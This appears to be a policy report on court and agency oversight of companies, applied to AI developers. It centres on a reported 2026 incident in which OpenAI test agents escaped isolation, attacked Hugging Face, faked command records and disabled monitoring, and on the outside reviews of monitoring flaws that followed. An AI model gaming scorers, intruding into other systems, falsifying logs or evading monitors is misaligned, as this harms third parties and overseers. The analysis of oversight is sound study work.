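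According to the Second Circuit's appeal ruling, *United States v. Apple Inc.; Texas v. Apple Inc* (2015), the dispute that followed began with the timetable. Bromwich was supposed to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, and Apple thought he had little to do until then. But he had understood from Cote that she wanted a fast start, so he asked to interview directors within four business days.

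When Apple's outside lawyers resisted, Bromwich wrote directly to the chief executive, Tim Cook, and to the board. He told one director that a monitor had to "crawl into a company". The companies he had monitored before had all accepted him as part of a settlement, and he said none had used outside lawyers to deal with him. Apple, by contrast, was still appealing the judgment and did not want to be treated as a willing partner.

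Bromwich's fees made matters worse. He proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including a 15% administrative fee, and another $1,025 an hour for a lawyer with the antitrust expertise he lacked. His bill for the first two weeks was $138,432. Apple paid, but the governments that had sued it approved his terms.

The appeal judges called the arrangement "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances", but didn't rule on whether Bromwich charged too much. Apple could see every new request as a way for him to earn more fees, and any complaint from Apple threatened the income of the person evaluating it. The two sides later agreed on $1,000 an hour in mediation. A flat fee, like the one in the Gujarat experiment, would have removed the suspicion that he was making requests to earn more, but it would have paid him the same for doing less.

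Cote refused to remove Bromwich in January 2014, and Apple lost its appeal in May 2015, but in between Apple won limits on his powers. In February 2014 the appeals court declined to suspend the monitorship because the governments accepted a narrow reading of those powers. Bromwich could evaluate Apple's compliance program and how the company explained it to staff, but not investigate whether employees were obeying antitrust law. He could demand only documents and interviews relevant to the program.

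This left a lot of room for cosmetic compliance. Bromwich could check whether an executive had received good antitrust training, but not whether she later fixed prices. An AI developer that won a similar ruling could show its monitor an excellent procedure for handling alerts while withholding the records of real alerts.

Apple also gained little by waiting to complain. Judge Jesse Furman wrote in a concurring opinion that Apple had a quick way to raise objections and had mostly failed to use it. Although Apple believed Bromwich had to wait 90 days, it didn't take the issue to Cote until that period was almost over. Cote acted promptly on the complaints she did hear, for example by confirming that employees could have lawyers present at interviews.

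An order imposed on an AI developer could avoid much of this by setting the monitor's start date, access and pay in advance, and by giving a judge only a few days to settle disputes. Otherwise, a 90-day dispute might last through an entire model release.

### Twitter after a change of owner

In May 2022 Twitter paid a $150 million penalty for violating a 2011 FTC order, according to Fortune (2023). The government had accused it of targeting ads with information that people gave to secure their accounts. According to MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Scrap X Corp. Deal With FTC Over Ad-Targeting Snafu*, Twitter accepted an updated order that required a stronger privacy and security program with independent evaluations. Elon Musk bought the company that October and later renamed it X.

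The order still bound Twitter, but journalists reported that November that senior privacy, security and compliance officials responsible for carrying it out had resigned. They also reported that a company lawyer had warned colleagues that engineers would have to certify their own compliance with the FTC's requirements. Although the reports don't establish that Twitter broke the order, self-certification would let engineers under pressure to release a feature decide whether it was ready. Facebook's order makes it harder to dismiss a compliance officer, but that protection doesn't prevent resignations.

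While investigating X, the FTC sent it 16 demand letters by July 2023 and sought to question Musk under oath. X asked a federal court to end the order and block the questioning. Judge Thomas Hixson refused that November. According to Insurance Journal, he wrote that the court "lacks the power" to relieve X of the FTC's requirements because the agency had issued them. He didn't decide whether X had complied.

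X then petitioned the FTC to set the order aside or end it in December 2026, more than 15 years early. The agency invited comments on the petition in June 2026 (FTC, 2026). X argued that everyone responsible for the original failures had left and that it had since built a world-class privacy program. It also said that the order cost millions of dollars, threatened free speech and held back American leadership in AI. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have announced a decision.

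Arlen and Kahan's theory gives some support to the argument about departures, since new leaders may not share the incentives that caused a violation. But Twitter reportedly also lost people whose job was to prevent further violations. A change of owner is therefore a good reason to reassess a company without assuming that it has improved. Senator Markey's office (2026) objected that X's reasoning would let any offender escape supervision by changing its name.

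Privacy groups opposed X's petition to scrap its FTC order, while 12 states led by Iowa supported it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). Swift (2026) predicts in *X petition could drive changes to 20-year US FTC consent orders* that other large technology companies will probably ask for the same treatment if X succeeds.

*Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, argues more generally for shorter orders. It proposes a default limit of ten years, with earlier end dates for particular provisions, because long orders can lock companies into outdated methods. This argument is strong in AI, where a technical safeguard may be obsolete in two years. A rule about who can stop a release should stay relevant much longer, so an order could give the two kinds of provision different end dates.

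### Rytr after a change of enforcer

The FTC approved its order against Rytr on December 16, 2024, over the dissents of two commissioners. Rytr's business stayed the same, but one of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman after the change of president. On December 22, 2025, he and the only other sitting member of the normally five-member commission voted to set the order aside (Bensur, 2026, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*).

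The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives mainly legal reasons for setting aside the order against Rytr. The original complaint had accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people. The new commissioners said this could be illegal if a company supplied deceptive marketing material, sold an inherently deceptive product, or knew or had reason to know that a customer would use the product to deceive. The complaint showed that some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but it didn't allege that anyone had published them. The commissioners said it also didn't show that the service was likely to cause substantial harm. They concluded that, without a violation, the order couldn't benefit consumers and unduly burdened AI innovation.

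These are serious arguments, and Ferguson had made some of them before the order took effect. No court decided which of the FTC's positions was right, because Rytr settled. Settlements in general have this weakness, since the company gives up its chance to contest the claim and a later official can say that nobody proved it. Apple's order would have been harder to undo in this way because it followed a trial.

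The procedure also makes an FTC order easier to relax than to tighten. The agency must notify a company of a proposed change and let it respond, unless the company waives that right. Rytr agreed to have its order removed, and the FTC needed no one else's consent. Meta has opposed the stricter terms the FTC proposed in 2023, which are still in dispute.

New agency leaders don't always abandon their predecessors' cases. At a hearing in November 2024, Ferguson questioned why the FTC would rewrite Meta's order instead of asking a court to hold the company in contempt, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Protests FTC Plan to Update Privacy Settlement*. But in 2026, with Ferguson as chairman, the government was defending the agency's power to reopen that order. The FTC could defend that power and still drop the changes.

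An order against an AI developer would probably last longer if a judge had to approve any change, or if several states could enforce it. The FTC is now investigating AI developers, but if it alone issued an order, whether that order lasted would depend on who ran the agency next. Under a decree like Meta's with the 29 states, if one new attorney general lost interest, the others could continue to enforce it.

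### From privacy reviews to model releases

Facebook's assessor can check whether a review happened before a launch, which risks it listed and which safeguards the company rejected. An assessor could check the same things for an AI model, along with whether the developer ran the tests it promised. It would be much harder to establish that the review reached the right answer and that the model was safe. Engineers can usually trace what data a new feature collects and where it goes, but people testing a model have to judge what it might do in situations they haven't tried.

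An AI developer's assessor would also need to see each review earlier, before the developer decides whether to deploy the system. Facebook's compliance officers send their reviews to its assessor every quarter, so a feature launched in early January may have been in use for months before the assessor reads about it. If the feature has a privacy problem, Facebook can switch it off but can't always recover data that outsiders have taken. An AI developer may have even less chance of undoing the damage if its agent has broken into another company's systems.

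Facebook's review applies to any new or modified "product, service, or practice". Similar wording would cover the public release of an AI model and probably its internal deployment. It would be less likely to cover an engineer's decision to let a training run continue after an alert, since that introduces nothing new. An order would have to name that kind of decision.

Facebook's order also doesn't specify who can stop a launch. It requires a record of the decision but doesn't give the assessor or the privacy committee a veto. A compliance officer can object with less fear of dismissal, but the order doesn't make the objection binding. Apple's monitor had even less influence, because he could recommend better training but had no authority over the company's business deals.

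The FTC's 2023 proposal would have let Meta's assessor block launches. But a material gap anywhere in the privacy program could have blocked every new product, including harmless ones, so the assessor would have been under heavy pressure to call each gap immaterial, especially since Meta was the client. A narrower version might work better for an AI developer, which might release five major models a year while a social media company makes a thousand product changes. An assessor could realistically examine the safeguards for each model and block only those that lacked them.

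Rytr's order banned a type of service outright, which avoided the problem of judging individual reviews. Anyone could have checked compliance by looking at what the company sold. But the ban also covered honest uses, such as helping a real customer draft a review. A ban on training models with dangerous hacking skills would also cover legitimate uses, because a developer may need such models to test its own defenses.

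## OpenAI's board safety committee under state agreements, and the lawsuits of 2026

Nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company promised California and Delaware that its board's Safety and Security Committee would keep the power to stop the release of a dangerous model. Facebook's privacy committee has no such veto. But the agents ran on models that OpenAI was still testing, and it is unclear whether a power over releases helps at that stage.

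### Conditions for a restructuring

The agreements with Delaware and California arose from OpenAI's plan to restructure, not from a violation. In 2024 OpenAI planned to become a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) that its nonprofit parent would no longer oversee. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review that October. Her office represents the people a Delaware nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

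Both attorneys general then set conditions for not objecting to the revised plan. Most of the details are in the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI on October 27. Because OpenAI wanted their consent, the states could ask for changes to its governance without proving that it had done anything wrong. After the restructuring closed, they could still enforce the terms but had no further approval to withhold.

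The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It controls the company through a special class of shares that lets only the foundation's board appoint the company's directors.

California's memorandum has no end date, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. That makes it more durable than an FTC order like Rytr's, although a future attorney general could still agree to end it. If OpenAI broke it, California would first have to sue in San Francisco Superior Court and win, because the memorandum isn't a consent decree.

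### The committee's powers and what its chair can see

The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and oversees the company's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It can require safeguards and halt a release even when a model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI also had to write a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security.

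Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the committee, has said that the agreements largely confirmed powers it already had. The memorandum's wording supports his account, since it refers to a September 2024 board resolution and to the practice before the restructuring. The states mainly made those powers harder to remove. For example, OpenAI must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority.

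Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and he receives the information its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety. Like those directors, he won't see an alert that managers leave out of the board papers.

The memorandum doesn't give him direct access to engineers, but it requires the company to lend the nonprofit, free of charge, whatever staff and technology it reasonably needs for its mission. The nonprofit's board has the final say on what it needs, so it could insist on investigators for the committee if it chose to. That may be the most useful power in the agreement for finding out what happens during a test.

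On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' profits. This rule addresses the conflict of interest that Arlen and Kahan worry about, but an outsider can't easily check why directors voted as they did. A director who wants to release a model on schedule can sincerely argue that it will benefit humanity.

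Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, though keeping the two separate might help. California required that, within a year, at least one more nonprofit director not serve on the company's board. Delaware likewise required two such directors in total, including Kolter. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies as independent.

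OpenAI must also make its senior managers available to California every quarter and give the state timely information about its operations. It has to give 21 days' notice before certain transactions, such as a change of control or a move of its headquarters out of California. The state may hire experts to review these transactions at the nonprofit's expense. But the agreement doesn't specifically require OpenAI to report safety incidents, such as an escape by AI agents, and the provision for paid experts doesn't cover such incidents.

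Critics disagreed about how much the states had won. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan, called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than that plan.

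### Two formal delays

Some evidence on Weissman's point emerged in May 2026, when Kolter testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, had brought against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had delayed others by requesting more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

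The testimony, which Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes in a later report, suggests that the committee does more than approve what managers propose. But OpenAI had an interest in showing that the nonprofit had real control, and Kolter was describing his own committee's work. The public doesn't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. If the delays were short, managers may have had little reason to resist them. The delays may also have come before the agreements with the states, in which case the states can't take credit for them.

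The committee's members are part-time directors, so they depend on others to investigate. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the same trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant to deny the nonprofit's oversight role. The company supports the nonprofit under a contract that isn't public, so the nonprofit may have help that outsiders can't see.

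By early September OpenAI also hadn't named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, though it had until late October to do so. The two directors it added in July joined both boards. Each runs a company that is a large enough customer to appear on OpenAI's website. This makes them less obviously independent than Kolter, though it doesn't make them unfit to judge safety.

### The warnings before the attack

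In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could hack. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reported that OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such tasks. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. Most of what the public knows about the next two months comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, and Not For Private Gain put many of the dates in order.

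On May 12, agents began exchanging messages on an improvised board. That month, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents with unrelated tasks were communicating, but it didn't understand the significance of this. On June 27, the staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to the hacking evaluation. They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".

The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the evaluations on July 7. The repair happened to erase the message board, but the agents found another way to communicate within days. About 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, and around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over the following weekend.

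Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI realized only afterward, about a week after the attack, that its own models were responsible, and said so publicly on July 21. It later acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, hadn't been running on these evaluations.

The public record doesn't identify who had the final say over the tests, but the responders could at least have recommended a stop on June 27. After the crash on July 4, the tests were already interrupted, and somebody had to restart them. That made July 7 a good moment for a second opinion, because a test that is already running can continue without anyone making a decision.

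A rule requiring the head of security to sign off after an escape might still have failed, because the staff who repaired the server may have thought it had crashed and so not applied the rule. A rule triggered by something staff could see, such as messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated, would have applied in May even though nobody understood the messages.

The warnings look clearer now than they did at the time. They would have been easier to overlook if OpenAI's staff saw hundreds of strange events during those weeks and nearly all were harmless. One employee admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". This could mean that the company had plenty of warning, or that its staff had become used to small escapes and stopped treating them as urgent. Either would be a reason to have someone other than the people running the tests decide whether to continue.

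### Could the committee have stopped the tests?

It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, and its known involvement began after the attack had caused damage. OpenAI has said the committee oversees the company's investigation. Outside researchers also examined the attack.

The memorandum can be read two ways on the committee's power over tests. The committee oversees model development and has the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security, so a test of dangerous hacking skills seems to fall under both powers. The committee may also require measures "up to and including halting the release" of a model. If that is the most drastic step it can take, it should be able to pause a test, which is usually a milder step. But a company could argue that stopping an expensive training run is more drastic than delaying a release, and so exceeds the committee's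 authority.

The contract between the company and the nonprofit might settle this, but OpenAI hasn't published it or explained which decisions it counts as relating to "safety and security". Kolter's testimony was about releases. The approval right is supposed to follow the practice before the restructuring, so OpenAI could also cite that practice to argue for reading the right narrowly.

Even part-time directors would have had enough time to act in this case. The agents had been communicating for about 60 days before the attack, and the responders gave their advice two weeks before it. A phone call to Kolter on June 27 would have left time for a special meeting. The call might not have changed anything if he had heard only that the responders saw no need to stop. He would have had to question them himself and find out that the monitors weren't running.

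OpenAI's written policies also leave a gap at this stage. Its Preparedness Framework covers models the company uses internally. But in May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and with the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain says the newer framework mostly covers models deployed outside the company. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for violating it, but it may barely cover tests like the ones in July.

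The people who supply the committee with risk assessments may also have changed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. OpenAI's head of safety systems had also announced his departure days before the attack.

Since the attack, OpenAI has stopped some of its own training. It paused part of its work in August as a new model, Astra, approached the highest level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The framework was supposed to set out safeguards for that level before any model reached it, but OpenAI designated Astra as having reached it without adding them. The company restarted its largest training run on August 28. It announced another pause, covering its most capable models, on September 25 and ended it on October 1, according to Headwaters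 Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

These pauses are good evidence that stopping training is practical, even for a company under intense commercial pressure. But it is unclear whether the committee asked for either pause, so they are weak evidence that the state agreements work. A company can also choose when to end a voluntary pause. The September pause lasted six days, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the problem in that time.

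### California goes to court

Bonta had opened an investigation by early September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 30. On November 16 he sued both the company and the OpenAI Foundation. Suing the Foundation could matter for the remedy because the safety committee belongs to it. If California wins, the judge could give the committee new duties directly instead of ordering the company to listen to the committee.

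California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its testing and by letting agents enter other organizations' systems without permission, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also claims that the testing is a public nuisance because the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social value of testing unsafely.

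The claim about misleading statements may be the easiest to prove, because the state can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did. Headwaters Wire reports that the state accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for, and OpenAI has admitted that one kind of monitor was off during the July tests. But a ruling on this claim alone might change only what OpenAI promises, whereas the nuisance claim is about the testing itself.

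The California Attorney General also alleges that the attack was part of a pattern. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK cautions that these aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In one alleged incident in June, OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. In another, agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

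In October OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order to stop a run automatically after an alert would fail if the agents could prevent the alert. The judge would also need to require monitoring that the agents can't access, and someone would have to test it.

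Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Eleven months earlier, the company had agreed to meet regularly and provide timely information about its operations. Whatever was said at those meetings, Bonta still thought he needed a subpoena to learn about the escapes. An agreement that listed the incidents OpenAI had to report, with a deadline for each, would have strengthened his position.

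The lawsuit relies on consumer-protection and nuisance law, not on the 2025 agreement. One likely reason is that OpenAI promised to maintain a committee with certain powers, which is different from promising to test its models safely. The committee could have had all those powers even while agents escaped from the company's systems. Not For Private Gain judged OpenAI compliant with the clause on halting releases, because Kolter had described the delays, but called it "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission. Proving that the directors broke that duty would require evidence of how they reached their decisions, which outsiders rarely have.

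### What California wants a judge to order

California wants an injunction to change OpenAI's practices, abatement (an order to end the nuisance), the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, the return of money or property the company gained through it, and civil penalties. The Associated Press, IBTimes UK and Headwaters Wire don't mention any request for an outside monitor or board changes in their accounts of the suit. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* refers only to court-ordered changes in the company's practices. A judge might still order either measure, or the two sides might include one in a settlement.

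The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on what counts as a violation. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents once, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them:

80 incidents × 2 defendants × $2,500 = $400,000.

If he counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that the agents allegedly took against Hugging Face, the total would be $88 million, less than 0.02% of the $500 billion valuation implied by the Foundation's stake in 2025. If he instead found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each as a violation, the total would be $5 billion. Only the $5 billion total would be likely to influence a decision about an expensive training run, and it depends on proving deception.

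The injunction is therefore likely to matter more than the penalties, if the judge can make it specific enough to enforce. For example, he could order OpenAI to run its monitors on every hacking evaluation and keep the records, because either side could check that it had. Being that specific about safety in general is hard, as the 2025 agreement shows. Its terms on board seats and meetings are precise, but its central safety duty depends on what directors are thinking.

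### OpenAI's reply and whether it could have known

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He added that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. The same week, OpenAI announced agreements giving four outside evaluators access to its models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

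The complaint about being singled out has some basis. Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, though it considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap. An order against OpenAI alone wouldn't bind its competitors, but that is a weak reason not to stop a dangerous practice at the company where the state has found the most evidence of it.

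The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI should have expected the attack. Both OpenAI and Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called it unprecedented, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta says it was entirely foreseeable, because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He objects to descriptions of "rogue" AI that make the event sound like science fiction.

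Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the industry, made a similar objection in July. She argued that talk of losing control leads people to overlook the simpler explanation that OpenAI gave its models a hacking task, along with access and incentives that made this behavior likely. If she is right, the remedy is mostly better engineering and supervision of tests. But if good engineers couldn't have predicted the models' behavior, a judge would have to consider whether OpenAI should run such tests before it has stronger containment.

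Both descriptions can be partly true. This may be the first time AI agents have attacked a company in quite this way, but OpenAI didn't need to predict the details to see that isolated agents shouldn't be communicating. Its staff saw that in May. A judge deciding how negligent the company was would want to know what they thought the messages were, whom they told and how many similar warnings had proved harmless. Bonta says OpenAI has withheld much of this kind of information.

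OpenAI will probably be able to defend its later conduct better than the tests. It published more about its failure than companies usually do, and it invited outsiders to investigate. But a judge deciding whether to grant an injunction will look mainly at the risk of further harm, and OpenAI's disclosure about agents that disabled monitoring came months after it had promised better safeguards. As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance.

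### Other cases against OpenAI

Most of the other government lawsuits are about what ChatGPT says to its users. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI when California filed. Those states allege that the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. British Columbia has sued over a mass school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The province alleges that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT.

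If these cases end in orders, the terms would probably resemble Meta's consent decree with 29 states. They could change what OpenAI tests before it releases a chatbot, but they would have little effect on an engineer's decision about experimental agents unless the settlement covered far more than the alleged harm.

Florida is the clearest exception. Its Attorney General sued both the company and the Foundation under consumer-protection and common law. The state wants independent guardrails for new models, which would reach further into training than anything in the 2025 agreements. A judge who finds that ChatGPT harmed its users might reasonably restrict ChatGPT, but would need further evidence to control the development of every future model. California's suit partly avoids this problem. The harm it alleges happened during testing, so an order about testing would be a much more natural remedy.

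The outcome of the FTC's investigation is even harder to predict. The agency could find no violation, or it could negotiate an order that requires an outside assessor, as Facebook's did. If the states win orders too, OpenAI could receive conflicting instructions about the same test. The authorities would have to prevent that while still overseeing engineering decisions. If they excluded those decisions from oversight, as prosecutors did at Boeing, the tests would be unsupervised again.

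## Outside assessors working inside AI developers

Outside assessors working inside AI developers are the closest thing those companies have to a monitor. In July 2026, OpenAI invited three outside researchers into its offices to read the records of its escaped agents. Two months later, California's attorney general resorted to a subpoena to learn about the agents.

### Six days of reading transcripts

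*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes how Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI first offered them two days on site at the end of July. It invited them back twice in August after they raised questions about the data, which brought the total to six days. They published on August 26, four weeks after they started. A corporate monitor on the schedule Gibson Dunn describes would have needed 180 days to deliver a first report.

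The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the hacking test had encouraged the behavior.

OpenAI supplied 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. The researchers also spoke at length with nine OpenAI employees. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model behind roughly 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use that model either.

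An outsider who depends on a company for records has to consider what the company may have left out. For the first two visits, OpenAI picked about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, it supplied a much larger set covering agents that had used the message board. The researchers then drew 100 board messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. A monitor could use the same check on any company that keeps two sets of related records.

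The investigation explained the attack better than the early accounts had. Many of the agents had received unsolvable tasks by mistake, and they looked for a way to fool the automated scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as outside their assignment. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The fakes that the researchers found were small tests, but a better fake would have been harder to find, both for them and for anyone else who supervises such tests by reading logs.

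The amount of material was a more basic difficulty. If an average transcript ran to 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read it and about 65 working years to read all 1,300. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked what they could. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large part of the data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of whatever agent they were reading about. When one described an attempt to slip malicious code into Hugging Face using stolen credentials, it didn't make clear that the attempt was malicious.

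GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have caught it. A court's monitor would also have to either rely on an unreliable model to do the reading or read more than people can.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The researchers said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the redactions they described in the text. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

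The assessors knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They wrote that this affected some judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. A company under an order to accept a monitor can't respond to a harsh report by refusing to have one next time.

The largest gap for someone interested in safety decisions is that all seven questions concern the models and the test. None covers why OpenAI's staff advised against stopping the evaluation on June 27 or who restarted it on July 7, so the public knows far less about the engineers' reasoning than about the agents'. The parties expressly excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. How the behavior arose in training was also out of scope, although METR had wanted investigators to be able to search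 training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### A test of OpenAI's monitoring

A quieter exercise at about the same time was closer to a monitor's job. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to watch its own agents, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them and lent them computers that stayed in the building.

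METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities, including one that an agent could have used to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions. OpenAI said it had since fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards on its production systems, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

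This is the best evidence so far that embedded assessors can improve a developer's safeguards. By trying to defeat the system, two people found serious flaws in three weeks that a review of OpenAI's policies probably wouldn't have revealed. But OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. The researchers had agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. If OpenAI had left a flaw unfixed, no authority would have had the 61-page report to check the company's claims against.

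### The September pledges and the White House Accord

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and his company committed to stronger independent assessment. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same and promised embedded evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems.

Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes it as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted by ITPro. According to the Associated Press, the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee of the kind OpenAI already had when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

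A developer could honor the accord without honoring Altman's pledge, because the two commitments differ. Someone who audits safety controls can confirm that a company has a procedure for alerts and usually follows it, but someone with an employee's access could watch staff argue about a particular alert. The accord is voluntary, and the FTC would have to establish what "employee-like" meant before it could hold OpenAI to the pledge.

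### METR's team at Anthropic

Negotiations over the details were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more flexible, and the company announced its terms on October 15.

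Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on risk assessment. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

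Only METR has this level of access. Evaluators on Anthropic's middle tier see less but can also publish without approval. Those on the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest tier, is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that large banks get teams of examiners with decades of established procedure behind them. He thought six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about the workload, though six people who choose well what to read could still catch a serious problem.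 Another difference is that bank examiners work for a government that can restrict the bank.

The embedded team hasn't yet shown how the redaction rules work in practice, but an earlier project at Anthropic gives some idea. Between August 12 and October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. The team saw internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models' test scores, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models.

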